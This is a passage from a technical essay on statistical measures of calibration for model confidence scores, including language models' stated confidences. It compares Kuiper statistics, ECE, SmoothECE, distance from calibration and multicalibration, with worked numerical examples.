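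For example, the answers that GPT-5.2 rated 95 in Dai and Wang's tests would take up 42.1% of the width of a cumulative plot. Since 85% of them were right, the curve would fall across them with a slope of −0.10, for a total drop of 0.042. The horizontal axis measures shares of answers, so the width for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it.

In the earlier example, 88 of the 100 answers at 0.82 confidence were right, as were 82 of the 100 at 0.88. The curve rises to 6/200 = 0.03 over the first half, a slope of 0.06, and falls back to zero over the second half. A single bin measures no error here because it uses only the curve's two endpoints, which are both zero.

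### Two summary statistics

The Kuiper statistic is the highest point of the curve minus the lowest, including the starting point C₀ = 0. It is 0.03 in the example, and calculating it requires no bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the curve's greatest distance from zero, which is also 0.03 here. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call these statistics ECCE-R and ECCE-MAD, short for the range and the maximum absolute deviation of the "empirical cumulative calibration error".

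An equivalent definition of the Kuiper statistic is easier to interpret. For any unbroken range of confidence, we can add up the residuals of the answers in it and divide by n. The Kuiper statistic is the largest absolute value that any range gives. The data therefore determine the range, whereas with ECE the analyst must fix the bins beforehand.

Tygert (2020), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, slightly prefers the Kuiper statistic because it does not depend on where the sum starts. Starting elsewhere shifts the whole curve up or down, which changes its distance from zero but not its range. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper statistics can differ considerably. For an image classifier's scores on 1,300 pictures of sidewinder rattlesnakes, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.071 and a Kuiper statistic of 0.108. The Kuiper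 statistic is larger because the curve goes well above zero as well as below it.

### How large the statistic gets by chance

If the confidences are calibrated, the curve is a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. An answer at confidence p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the curve's final height is

σ = (1/n) · √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ).

This quantity, the noise scale, depends only on the confidences and the number of answers, so an analyst can compute it without marking any answers. Plots usually include a triangle at the origin that extends 2σ above and below zero, as a guide to how much movement could be due to chance.

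Tygert (2023), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, brings together the results needed for a formal test. As the number of answers grows, the Kuiper statistic divided by σ comes to follow the distribution of the range of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, over one unit of time. The theorem requires distinct confidences, independent answers and no single answer that supplies a noticeable share of the total variance. The average range is 2√(2/π), or about 1.6. If x is the observed ratio, the P-value, which is the probability that a calibrated model would produce a ratio at least this large, is

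P = 1 − Σ ( 8/x² + 8/((2k − 1)²π²) ) · exp( −(2k − 1)²π² / (2x²) ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

For x above 2, this is very nearly eight times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The 5% threshold is 2.5σ and the 1% threshold is 3.0σ. For confidences near 0.8, this gives:

| Answers | σ | Average Kuiper statistic if calibrated (1.6σ) | 5% threshold (2.5σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
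| 100 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, σ is √25.32 / 200 = 0.0252. The Kuiper statistic of 0.03 is therefore 1.19σ, less than the 1.6σ that noise alone produces on average, and the P-value is 0.80. If the model gave 2,000 answers with the same accuracies, the statistic would still be 0.03 but σ would be 0.0080. The statistic would then be 3.77σ and the P-value about 0.0007.

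The formula holds in the limit of large samples. To check it on smaller ones, Tygert simulated 100,000 calibrated datasets at each of three sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers) for three distributions of confidence. The P-values were somewhat too large at all three sizes, and most so at 100 answers, so the test raised fewer false alarms than its significance level allows.

The documentation in Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, part of a package that measures and repairs calibration, uses a looser rule of thumb and treats values above 2σ as a sign of miscalibration. By the formula, a single calibrated group exceeds 2σ about 18% of the time. This is more often than the familiar two-standard-deviation rule would suggest, because that rule applies to a single average and the Kuiper statistic is the largest of many values.

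Answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100% add nothing to σ. A single wrong answer among them disproves calibration, but it moves the curve for 1,000 answers by only 0.001, which is too little for the test to detect. An evaluator should therefore report the error rate at 100% next to the statistic. If every confidence is 100%, σ is zero, and Meta's code returns infinity if any answer is wrong.

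### The size of an error and the evidence for it

The two versions of the example have the same Kuiper statistic but very different P-values. The statistic estimates the size of the miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, while its ratio to σ measures the strength of the evidence that there is any. For a given amount of miscalibration, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of answers, so a huge group can fail the test because of a tiny error, as with T-Cal.

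In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Californian households own a tablet computer, then recalibrated the predictions.

| Households | Kuiper before | Expected from noise | Kuiper after | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| All of California | 0.057 | 0.0050 | 0.0037 | 0.0045 |

After recalibration, the Orange County statistic was almost four times the statewide one. But neither was larger than the average for calibrated predictions, so the difference is weak evidence of which model was better calibrated.

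Noise also biases the unscaled Kuiper statistic upward, which qualifies the claim by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues that the cumulative statistics lack the bias of ECE. For a calibrated group of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, the statistic averages up to 0.064, compared with 0.097 for ECE with ten bins. Both figures fall by a factor of ten at 10,000 answers. The statistic's advantage is that its noise depends only on the confidences, not on a number of bins. For a small group, evaluators should still always publish σ with the statistic.

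### Tied confidences

The theory assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, but stated confidences often tie. The order of the tied answers then affects the path of the curve, just as it affects equal-mass bins.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right. If the 20 wrong answers come first, the curve falls to −0.16 and climbs back to zero. The Kuiper statistic is then 0.16, or 4σ, with a P-value of 0.00025, even though the accuracy equals the confidence. A random order gives a statistic between 0.04 and 0.05 on average, which is also an artifact of the order.

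The solution is to read the curve only after the last answer at each distinct value. The statistic in this case is then 0, as it should be. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, the readings are 0, 0.03 and 0, and the statistic is 0.03 regardless of row order.

Published work handles ties in different ways. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put them in random order, and changed their image classifier's scores by about one part in 100 million to make them distinct. Tygert's 2023 paper also allows averaging the outcomes at each distinct value and weighting each average by the number of answers, which is equivalent to reading the curve only at the ends of ties. Tygert compared the two methods on household survey data and concluded that neither has any substantial drawback. For Los Angeles, random order gave 7.5σ and averaging gave 7.2σ. But that sample had only about six households per distinct income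 (35,364 households and 5,587 incomes), and ties are much harder to handle when a language model puts two fifths of its answers on one value.

Meta's code does neither. It sorts by confidence and adds up the residuals row by row, so the order of the rows in the input can change the result. This is dangerous if someone has sorted the file by correctness or by a feature related to it. An evaluator can collapse the rows to one per distinct confidence value before calling the function, with the count as the weight, but must then compute σ from the original rows, because the code would treat each collapsed row as one heavily weighted answer and make σ too large.

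Reading the curve at fewer points can only lower the statistic, so the standard P-value becomes too large. In the extreme case, a model always states the same confidence, and the statistic is the absolute value of the curve's final height. Under calibration, this averages 0.8σ instead of 1.6σ, and the formula gives a P-value about four times the correct one in the range that matters. Tygert says the Brownian formula should also hold for the averaged version if no single answer supplies much of the variance. The constant-confidence case shows that this condition is not sufficient. The formula also requires that no single distinct confidence value supply much of the variance, and stated confidences seldom meet that requirement.

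Consistency resampling, the simulation that Lee and colleagues recommend for T-Cal, corrects the P-value. The analyst keeps the stated confidences fixed and reads each simulated curve only at the ends of the ties. For the 200 answers at 0.82 and 0.88, a normal approximation to this simulation gives the statistic an average of 0.96σ under calibration and a P-value of 0.29, compared with 0.80 from the standard formula. The observed 1.19σ is therefore above the average for noise, but not unusual. With 2,000 answers, the correction lowers the P-value from 0.0007 to about 0.0002.

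### Statistical power compared with ECE

The main theoretical argument for the cumulative statistics concerns power, the ability to detect miscalibration when it exists. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues consider what happens as the number of answers grows and the bins become narrower. If the number of answers per bin stays bounded over some range of confidence, the expected ECE of a calibrated model does not go to zero. For squared ECE, this noise floor is

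∫ s(1 − s) / ν(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = 1,

where ν(s) is the number of answers in the bin that contains confidence s. With 16 answers in every bin, the floor is 1/96, or about 0.01, no matter how many answers there are in total. Some miscalibrated models are then impossible to tell apart from calibrated ones. The Kuiper statistic goes to zero for a calibrated model and stays above zero for any fixed miscalibrated one, so with enough data it distinguishes the two.

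The theorem is correct, but its conditions matter. If an analyst keeps 15 bins as the data grow, each bin holds more answers and the noise disappears, but the cancellation inside wide bins that Kumar and colleagues described remains. Increasing the number of bins slowly, say with the square root of the sample size, removes both problems in the limit. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that ECE needs an "infinitely higher" density of observations, but this means only that the number of answers per bin must grow without limit, at any speed. Their version of ECE also weights each bin by its width rather than by its share of answers. For a language model with most of its confidences above 0.9, that would give great weight to bins with hardly any answers.

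Their simulations closely match the theorem. With 16 answers per bin, ECE was about the same for calibrated and miscalibrated data at every sample size, while the Kuiper statistic separated them more clearly as the sample grew. But splitting a million answers into bins of 16 makes more than 60,000 bins, and few people would use that many.

The results on real images are more informative. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues tested the scores of ResNet18, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures. For the 1,300 pictures of night snakes, ECE varied from about 0.1 to about 0.4 depending on the number of bins. The Kuiper statistic was 0.083, or 6.8σ, with a P-value below one in ten billion. Much of the variation in ECE is noise from very narrow bins. A sensible analyst using ten bins would also have found these scores miscalibrated, but the size of the reported error would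 have depended on the choice of bins.

On all 1,281,167 images together, ECE with equal-width bins stayed between about 0.051 and 0.058 as the number of bins rose from 8 to 1,024. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that ECE could be a decent metric in this setting. The cumulative plot still showed that the third of the images with scores of at least 0.97 were well calibrated, which was not easy to see in the binned diagrams. Avoiding bins therefore helps most in groups of hundreds or a few thousand answers, the size of many groups in evaluations of language models.

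Lee and colleagues prove that T-Cal, which uses bins, is essentially the best possible test when the gap between accuracy and confidence varies smoothly. Their impossibility result concerns irregular faults and applies to every test, including the Kuiper test. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim by Guy and colleagues, who cite Lee and colleagues as proof that ECE's failure is unavoidable in any method based on bins. The result also doesn't contradict Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, because the Kuiper test detects any particular fault given enough data.

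### Errors that change sign repeatedly

The Kuiper statistic avoids cancellation within bins, but errors in different bands of confidence can still cancel. If a model is underconfident by six points in one band, overconfident by six in the next, and so on, the curve rises and falls but stays near zero. The true calibration error is 0.06 however many bands there are, but the Kuiper statistic is 0.06 divided by the number of bands.

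Detection requires a lot of data. The table shows how many answers are needed for the error alone, without noise, to reach the 5% threshold, assuming confidences near 0.85 and bands with equal shares of the answers. The last column gives the same figure for a chi-squared test on ten bins that line up with the bands.

| Bands with alternating errors | Kuiper statistic without noise | Answers needed, Kuiper | Answers needed, chi-squared |
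|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same sign throughout) | 0.06 | 220 | 650 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 890 | 650 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 22,000 | 650 |

The Kuiper test is better at finding plain overconfidence and far worse at finding rapid alternation between overconfidence and underconfidence. The same is true in comparison with T-Cal when samples are very large. Suppose the gap between confidence and accuracy changes at most in proportion to the change in confidence. A gap that alternates m times can then reach only about 1/m, which gives a Kuiper statistic of about 1/m². With n answers, this exceeds the noise only if the gap is larger than roughly n to the power −1/4, whereas T-Cal can detect gaps of roughly n to the power −2/5. For 10,000 answers, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.025 before constant factors.

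How much this matters depends on which faults language models have. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard predictions and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern that changes sign once as confidence rises. One sign change at most halves the statistic, which is tolerable. More frequent sign changes are more plausible after a repair has removed the broad error and left only irregularities. They could also occur if a model used round numbers differently from the values between them, for example by stating 90 by default and 92 only after a calculation.

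For stated confidences, the chi-squared test on distinct values is an easy safeguard. Its P-value for the 200 answers at 0.82 and 0.88 is 0.054, compared with 0.29 for the simulated Kuiper test. With 2,000 answers, its P-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If some values have few answers, simulation can replace the chi-squared approximation. An evaluator can run both the chi-squared and Kuiper tests, each with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. For token probabilities and outside predictors, T-Cal can replace the chi-squared test.

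### What a value of 0.03 means

The Kuiper statistic is harder to interpret than an average gap in percentage points because it multiplies the share of answers in the worst range of confidence by the average gap in that range. A value of 0.03 could mean a gap of three points across all answers, six points across half of them, or 30 points across a tenth, which are very different faults for a user.

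In the most common case, a model is overconfident at every level. The curve then falls throughout, and apart from noise the Kuiper statistic equals mean confidence minus accuracy, as ECE does. When the gaps have mixed signs, the Kuiper statistic is at least as large as the overall difference between accuracy and mean confidence and no larger than the true calibration error. A Kuiper statistic well above the overall difference is therefore a sign that errors in opposite directions are canceling.

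Reporting the range that produces the statistic solves most of the problem. The highest and lowest points of the curve mark the ends of the worst range, and the slope between them is the average gap. In the example, an evaluator could write that the model was underconfident by six points on the half of its answers with confidence 0.82, and that the Kuiper statistic was therefore 0.03. Because the same data are used to choose the range and measure its gap, the gap will tend to look larger than it is, especially in a small group.

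An analyst who uses cumulative differences can still choose the statistic (Kuiper or Kolmogorov–Smirnov), the order of ties, and the weights, although Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues write that "fudging their results is simply impossible" because the statistics have no parameters to adjust. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), for instance, weights each residual by its score so that confident judgments count more. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also applies the Kuiper statistic to language models that grade answers. These choices are fewer than those involved in binning and usually matter less, but an evaluator should fix them before seeing the results.

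### Answers that are not independent

The formula for σ adds up the variances of the answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent. Tygert assumes this throughout and calls dependence "far beyond the scope" of the 2023 paper. Evaluations of language models often break this assumption. They may include several wordings of the same question, several sampled answers to each question, or ten questions about one passage. A mistake in the answer key then affects every copy of a question.

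Suppose an evaluator asks each question in five wordings, and a calibrated model gives all five the same confidence and gets them all right or all wrong. The file has five times as many rows as independent observations, so the true noise is √5 (about 2.2) times the computed σ. The test would raise a false alarm about 86% of the time instead of 5%. If the correlation between the residuals of the five copies were only 0.2, the rate would still be about 25%.

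The chi-squared test, T-Cal and the confidence interval for squared ECE also assume independent answers, so dependence is no reason to prefer these binned methods. An evaluator can account for dependence by treating the question, or the passage, as the unit of observation. One way is to keep one randomly chosen answer per question, which wastes data but makes the formula valid again if the questions are unrelated. Another is to keep all the answers and estimate the noise from the variation between questions.

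*A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (2021) extends the method to compare two groups with each other, and Guy and colleagues take the largest scaled statistic over many groups. Dependence between answers would distort both approaches, since each relies on the same estimate of noise.

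## Smoothed calibration error and distance from calibration

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the requirement that a measure of calibration should change little when the scores change little. Neither ECE nor the Kuiper statistic meets this requirement. ECE fails it even when computed exactly, with unlimited data and a separate bin for every distinct confidence.

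Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its accuracy matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. If the confidence of the right answers rises to 0.501 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.499, all the answers at 0.501 are right and all those at 0.499 are wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.499 at both values, so the ECE is also 0.499, although every score moved by only 0.001. When the scores are binned, the result depends on the arbitrary placement of the bin edges. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5 and give an ECE of 0.499, while 15 bins put both values in the middle bin and give 0. The Kuiper statistic also jumps, from 0 to about 0.25.

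The requirement makes most sense when people will act on the scores as they stand, because someone who reads "50%" beside both a right and a wrong answer can't use a difference in the third decimal place. A defender of ECE could still argue that the jump reflects real information, since a program could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly by replacing 0.501 with 1 and 0.499 with 0. The requirement also matters more for token probabilities and outside predictors than for stated confidences, which seldom differ by as little as a tenth of a percentage point.

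### The nearest calibrated scores

Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change that would make the scores perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = min E|f(x) − g(x)|, over all perfectly calibrated g.

Here f(x) is the score for question x and g(x) is its replacement. In the example, moving every score back to 0.5 restores calibration, so the distance is 0.001. ECE is also a distance, but to the particular set of calibrated scores made by replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence. The distance from calibration is measured to the nearest calibrated scores, so it is never larger than the exact ECE and may be much smaller.

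The ECE and the distance from calibration are equal if a model is overconfident at every level. Calibrated scores must have a mean equal to the accuracy, so if mean confidence is 0.1 above the accuracy, the scores have to fall by at least 0.1 on average. The ECE is also 0.1 in this case.

Errors of mixed sign are harder, because confidences and marks alone don't determine the distance. Take the earlier model that got 88 of 100 answers right at 0.82 confidence and 82 of 100 right at 0.88. If every question at 0.82 had the same 88% chance of a right answer, and every question at 0.88 the same 82% chance, the smallest change that would calibrate the model would be to give all 200 answers 0.85, an average change of 0.03. The same data could also come from a model that always gets some of these questions right and the others wrong. Raising six right answers from 0.82 to 0.88 and lowering six wrong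 ones from 0.88 to 0.82 would then be enough, which changes 12 scores by 0.06 each, or 0.0036 on average over the 200.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, which are the smallest and largest distances consistent with the confidences and marks. The upper distance is also the cheapest repair that uses only the old score. They prove that

lower distance ≤ distance ≤ upper distance ≤ 4·√(lower distance).

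The square root is unavoidable because no measure that uses only confidences and marks can approximate the distance more closely than this kind of quadratic relationship allows.

For people who must use bins, they also suggest adding the average bin width to the binned ECE. Apart from sampling error, the sum is at least as large as the upper distance, so a small sum guarantees that the scores are close to calibrated. With 15 equal-width bins, this adds 0.067, which is larger than many of the errors that evaluators want to measure.

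### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error is easier to compute than the distance. It weights each residual by a function w of the confidence and takes the largest average that any permitted function gives:

smooth calibration error = max E[ w(p)·(y − p) ].

The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and two weights can differ by no more than their confidences do, so confidences 0.002 apart have weights at most 0.002 apart. Without the second limit, w could be 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and the result would be the ECE. With it, the smoothed calibration error in the 0.499 and 0.501 example is only about 0.0005.

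Błasiok and colleagues prove that this error lies between half and twice the lower distance. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) therefore treats it as the best available approximation to the distance.

It also has a practical meaning. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, use an earlier theorem that links it to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. Let s be the smooth calibration error, and let G be the largest reduction in the Brier score from adding a correction that changes no faster than the confidence. Then

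s² ≤ G ≤ 2s.

In the example, such a correction lowers the Brier score only from about 0.249 to 0.248. Replacing 0.499 with 0 and 0.501 with 1 would lower it to zero, but that correction is far too abrupt, and smooth calibration error measures only the faults that a gentle correction can fix.

This makes it a blunt instrument for models that use a narrow range of confidence. If all the confidences lie within a range of width R, the weights can differ by at most R, and it follows that

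smooth calibration error ≤ |accuracy − mean confidence| + (R/2)·ECE.

For a model whose confidences all lie between 0.8 and 1, the second term is at most a tenth of the ECE, so the measure adds little to the overall difference between accuracy and mean confidence. For the model with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, it is 0.0018.

### How SmoothECE works

A reliability diagram shows binned ECE directly, but smooth calibration error has no such picture, which may be one reason why bins remain popular. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, designed a measure that has one. SmoothECE replaces bins with a kernel, a bell-shaped weighting that spreads each residual over nearby confidences. The bandwidth h is the standard deviation of the bell. The steps are as follows:

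1. At each point t between 0 and 1, average all the residuals, weighting each by the height at t of a bell centered on its confidence. Bells that would extend past 0 or 1 are reflected back.
2. Take the absolute value of this average and integrate it over t. The result is the error at bandwidth h.
3. Find the bandwidth at which the error equals h, and report that number.

In symbols, the error at bandwidth h is

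E(h) = ∫ | (1/n) Σ K_h(t, pᵢ)·(yᵢ − pᵢ) | dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,

where K_h is the reflected bell. A wider bell lets more residuals of opposite sign cancel, so E(h) never rises as h grows. It therefore meets the rising line E = h exactly once, and a program can find the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval. The analyst chooses nothing.

The rule comes from two bounds. The lower distance is at most E(h) + h, which gets worse as the bandwidth grows, while E(h) is at most (1 + 1/h) times the lower distance, which gets worse as it shrinks. Setting h equal to the error balances them and gives

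½·(lower distance) ≤ SmoothECE ≤ 2·√(lower distance).

The table compares the measures on three models, assuming unlimited data. The SmoothECE values come from applying the rule to each example.

| Measure | Right at 0.501, wrong at 0.499 | Confidences 0.82 and 0.88, accuracies swapped | Overconfident by 0.1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.499 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Kuiper statistic | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
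| Distance from calibration | 0.001 | 0.03 or less | 0.1 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.1 |
| SmoothECE | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.1 |

SmoothECE avoids the large jump in the first example, but its value is still about 20 times the distance. A SmoothECE of 0.02 is compatible with a lower distance from 0.0001 to 0.04, so it isn't a reliable measure of the average amount by which the scores need to change.

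### The dispute over bandwidth

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that kernels, like bins, hide real errors when they are wide and let in noise when they are narrow. Guy and colleagues repeat the objection and call such metrics "irreparably problematic". Błasiok and Nakkiran agree that the bandwidth is crucial, but reply that SmoothECE sets it by a rule and that theorems relate the result to a defined distance.

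The objection holds for many kernel methods. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko, 2026) studies estimators that use a kernel to estimate accuracy at each confidence, then average the squared gaps between accuracy and confidence. The usual rule picks the bandwidth that best fits the distribution of confidences, regardless of which answers are correct. This bandwidth tends to be too narrow, so noise inflates the measured error, as it does with narrow bins.

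Zhou and colleagues instead pick the bandwidth whose estimated accuracies best reproduce the observed squared errors. For right-or-wrong answers, this means predicting whether each answer is right from the other answers and weighting the mistake by |1 − 2p|, where p is the answer's confidence, so answers with confidence 0.5 don't affect the choice. For one image classifier and 20,000 images, the estimates differed from the reference value by an average of 0.0115 with the usual rule, 0.0007 with the new rule and 0.0019 with fifteen equal-width bins, so a kernel with a bad bandwidth did worse than bins. For another classifier, the bins did better than either rule. The comparison favors the new rule, because Zhou and colleagues computed the reference values by applying it to a larger pool of images.

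These results don't refute SmoothECE, which smooths residuals instead of estimating an accuracy curve and chooses its bandwidth by a different rule. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that its sample value approaches its true value as the sample grows, and that the true value is zero only for a calibrated model. With enough data, SmoothECE can therefore tell any fixed miscalibrated model from a calibrated one, as the Kuiper statistic can, so the claim that kernel methods are beyond repair is too strong. Lane finds that kernel estimates generally do better than bins. For example, their squared error falls faster as the sample grows.

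But a rule for the bandwidth only makes the trade-off for the analyst and doesn't remove it. SmoothECE loses detail whenever the measured error is large, whether the error comes from the model or from noise. If a model is overconfident by 0.2 everywhere, the bandwidth is also 0.2, and the smoothed diagram mixes answers at 0.6 confidence with answers at 0.8. Using the rule also means choosing to give little weight to errors that alternate rapidly with confidence, since small changes to the scores would remove them. That choice is reasonable for a reader who treats 81% and 83% alike.

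The choice between binning and smoothing is clearer for most stated confidences. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend separate bins when a predictor uses only a few values, as in Finnish rain forecasts given in multiples of 10%. Smoothing a language model's stated confidences would likewise blend distinct values.

### Smoothing in a group of 100 answers

Smoothing reduces noise in a small group but does not remove it. Suppose 100 calibrated answers have confidences spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. By a rough calculation, their SmoothECE averages about 0.04, compared with 0.097 for ECE with ten equal-mass bins at similar confidences. The bandwidth rule helps because noise raises the error, and a larger error widens the kernel, which averages away some of the noise. If all 100 answers had a confidence of exactly 0.8, SmoothECE would be the absolute difference between accuracy and 0.8, which averages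 0.032.

With 10,000 answers spread over the same range, the average falls to between 0.008 and 0.009. The small group's value is about five times the large group's, although both are calibrated; for binned ECE and the Kuiper statistic, the ratio is ten. The noise in SmoothECE falls more slowly because the kernel narrows as the sample grows, so the number of answers averaged at each point grows more slowly than the sample. When confidences are spread out, the noise shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of answers. This agrees with Błasiok and Nakkiran's bound, in which the number of answers needed for a precision of ε at bandwidth h grows as 1/(hε²). Halving the smallest detectable error therefore takes about eight times as many answers.

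A SmoothECE of 0.04 in a group of 100 is thus no evidence of miscalibration. The model with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88 has a true SmoothECE of 0.036, so its miscalibration would be indistinguishable from noise. An evaluator can estimate the noise level by simulating calibrated marks for the same confidences, as with T-Cal and the Kuiper statistic. Two groups will usually have different bandwidths, so the evaluator should publish the curves or fix one bandwidth for both before comparing where their errors lie.

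The Laplace kernel calibration error, which Błasiok and colleagues recommended before SmoothECE, is also affected by noise. It multiplies the residuals of every pair of answers, gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences, and takes the square root of the average. The average includes each residual multiplied by itself, which causes the same bias as in squared ECE. For a calibrated group, the average square of this measure is exactly σ², so its typical size is 0.04 for 100 answers with confidences near 0.8.

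### Distance from calibration on many groups

A natural extension would be to measure the scores' distance from multicalibration, which is calibration in every group of a given collection. In 2026, Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, examined two ways to define this distance and found a serious fault in each.

One way to measure miscalibration across groups is to compute the distance from calibration in each group, multiply it by the group's share of the data, and report the largest result. Samples give a rough estimate of this worst-group distance, but a small value can be misleading. Derhake and colleagues construct scores that are nearly calibrated in each of two overlapping groups but need a large change to halve the worst-group distance. Because the groups share questions, correcting the scores for one can spoil the calibration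 of the other.

The other way is to find the nearest scores that are calibrated in every group at once. The distance to them directly measures how much the scores must change, but no finite sample can determine it. Derhake and colleagues prove this with three equally common questions, A, B and C. One group contains A and B, and the other contains B and C. The chances of a right answer are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 + α for C, and every answer gets a confidence of 0.5.

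If α is zero, half the answers in each group are right, so the scores are calibrated in both and the distance is zero. If α is even slightly above zero, the second group's accuracy is 0.5 + α/2. Giving B and C that confidence would calibrate the second group but miscalibrate the first, where A and B need 0.5. The true chances are then the only scores calibrated in both groups, and they are at an average distance of more than 0.3. To estimate the distance, an auditor would have to know whether α is exactly zero, which no amount of data can show.

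Their solution is to take the largest distance that arises when the true chances change by a vanishingly small amount. They prove that, if the groups together cover all the questions, this repaired distance equals the distance to scores that are calibrated in every group and every intersection of groups. It also has a simple formula. Divide the questions into cells according to exactly which groups they belong to, and then

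repaired distance = Σ (share of cell c) · (distance from calibration in cell c), summed over the cells.

In the example, each question is its own cell, and the repaired distance is 0.3 even when α is zero. The repaired measure is therefore stricter than the original requirement, because it treats these scores as badly miscalibrated even though they are perfectly calibrated in both named groups.

When groups don't overlap, as with history and medicine in the first example of cancellation, the cells are the groups. The model was off by 0.1 in each group, so the repaired distance is 0.1, while the pooled distance is zero.

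Overlapping groups require much more data. Ten groups can produce 1,023 cells, which leaves about ten answers per cell in a test set of 10,000. Derhake and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to distinguish a repaired distance of 0 from one of 0.5 grows exponentially with the number of groups. They also prove that estimation is feasible when there are few cells and none is very small, but the guarantee is loose. With ℓ cells and an estimate θ, the upper limit is 4·√(ℓθ) plus a term for sampling error. For four cells and an estimate of 0.01, the limit is 0.8 before adding that term.

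## Multicalibration: what the guarantee promises and what it costs

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced multicalibration in *Multicalibration* as a fairness requirement for predictions about people. It requires predictions to be calibrated in every subpopulation that a chosen class of computations can identify, including overlapping ones. For a language model, the prediction is a confidence score and the outcome is whether the answer is correct.

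### The definition and its tolerance

The definition needs a collection of groups and a tolerance α between 0 and 1. Scores are α-multicalibrated if, in every group of the collection, one can set aside at most a share α of the answers so that the rest satisfy, at every score v,

| accuracy of the group's answers with score v − v | ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the test can exclude up to 50 answers from a group of 1,000. Among the remaining answers, the accuracy at each score must be within five percentage points of that score. The model that states 0.8 on every history and medical question fails this test in both groups.

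Later work often averages the gaps over a group instead, and the limit on that average can be much looser for small groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, require the average squared gap in a group to be less than α divided by the group's share of the answers. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can reach about 4.5 points in a group with half the answers, 10 points in one with a tenth, and 32 points in one with a hundredth. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) multiplies each group's ECE by its share and takes the largest product. A tolerance of 0.01 then places no limit on the ECE of a group with 1% of the answers. Scores that are "0.01-multicalibrated" under different definitions can therefore offer a small group very different protection.

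### Multiaccuracy: correct averages in each group

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that the average residual be zero in every group. The scores must be right on average for medicine and for Swahili, but they can be wrong at individual score levels. The earlier model that got 91% of its medical answers right at 0.81 confidence and 79% right at 0.89 was multiaccurate on medicine, because its two ten-point errors canceled.

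Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration. An analyst gives each group g its own correction λ_g, adds to every score the corrections of all the groups that the answer belongs to, and chooses the corrections that minimize the squared error. At the minimum, a small change in λ_g cannot lower the error, so the residuals in g must sum to zero. A version based on logistic regression has the same property and keeps the scores between 0 and 1. For 20 groups, the analyst estimates about 20 numbers, while multicalibration with ten score levels needs accurate estimates for up to 200 combinations of group and level.

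### How the basic repair works

The repair algorithm treats each combination of group and score level as a cell. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, which is a variant of the original, the steps are as follows:

1. In every cell, compute the gap between accuracy and score, square it, and multiply it by the cell's share of all answers.
2. If the results are small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise take the cell with the largest result and replace its score by its accuracy.
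4. Round the scores to a fixed grid and start again.

In the history and medicine example, each topic has 500 answers scored 0.8, with an accuracy of 0.9 in history and 0.7 in medicine. Each cell has a weighted squared gap of 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The algorithm changes the history scores to 0.9 and then the medical scores to 0.7, leaving no gap.

The Brier score, or mean squared error, was 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 before the repair. It falls to 0.155 after the first change and 0.15 after the second. Each fall equals the weighted squared gap that the algorithm has just removed, and this always holds. In a cell with accuracy a in which every answer has score v, the mean squared error is

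a(1 − a) + (a − v)²,

and replacing v by a removes the second term. The algorithm therefore always makes the change that lowers the Brier score most.

The procedure must stop eventually, because each change lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount and the score cannot go below zero. If that amount is 0.0005, a procedure that starts at a score of 0.16 can make at most 320 changes.

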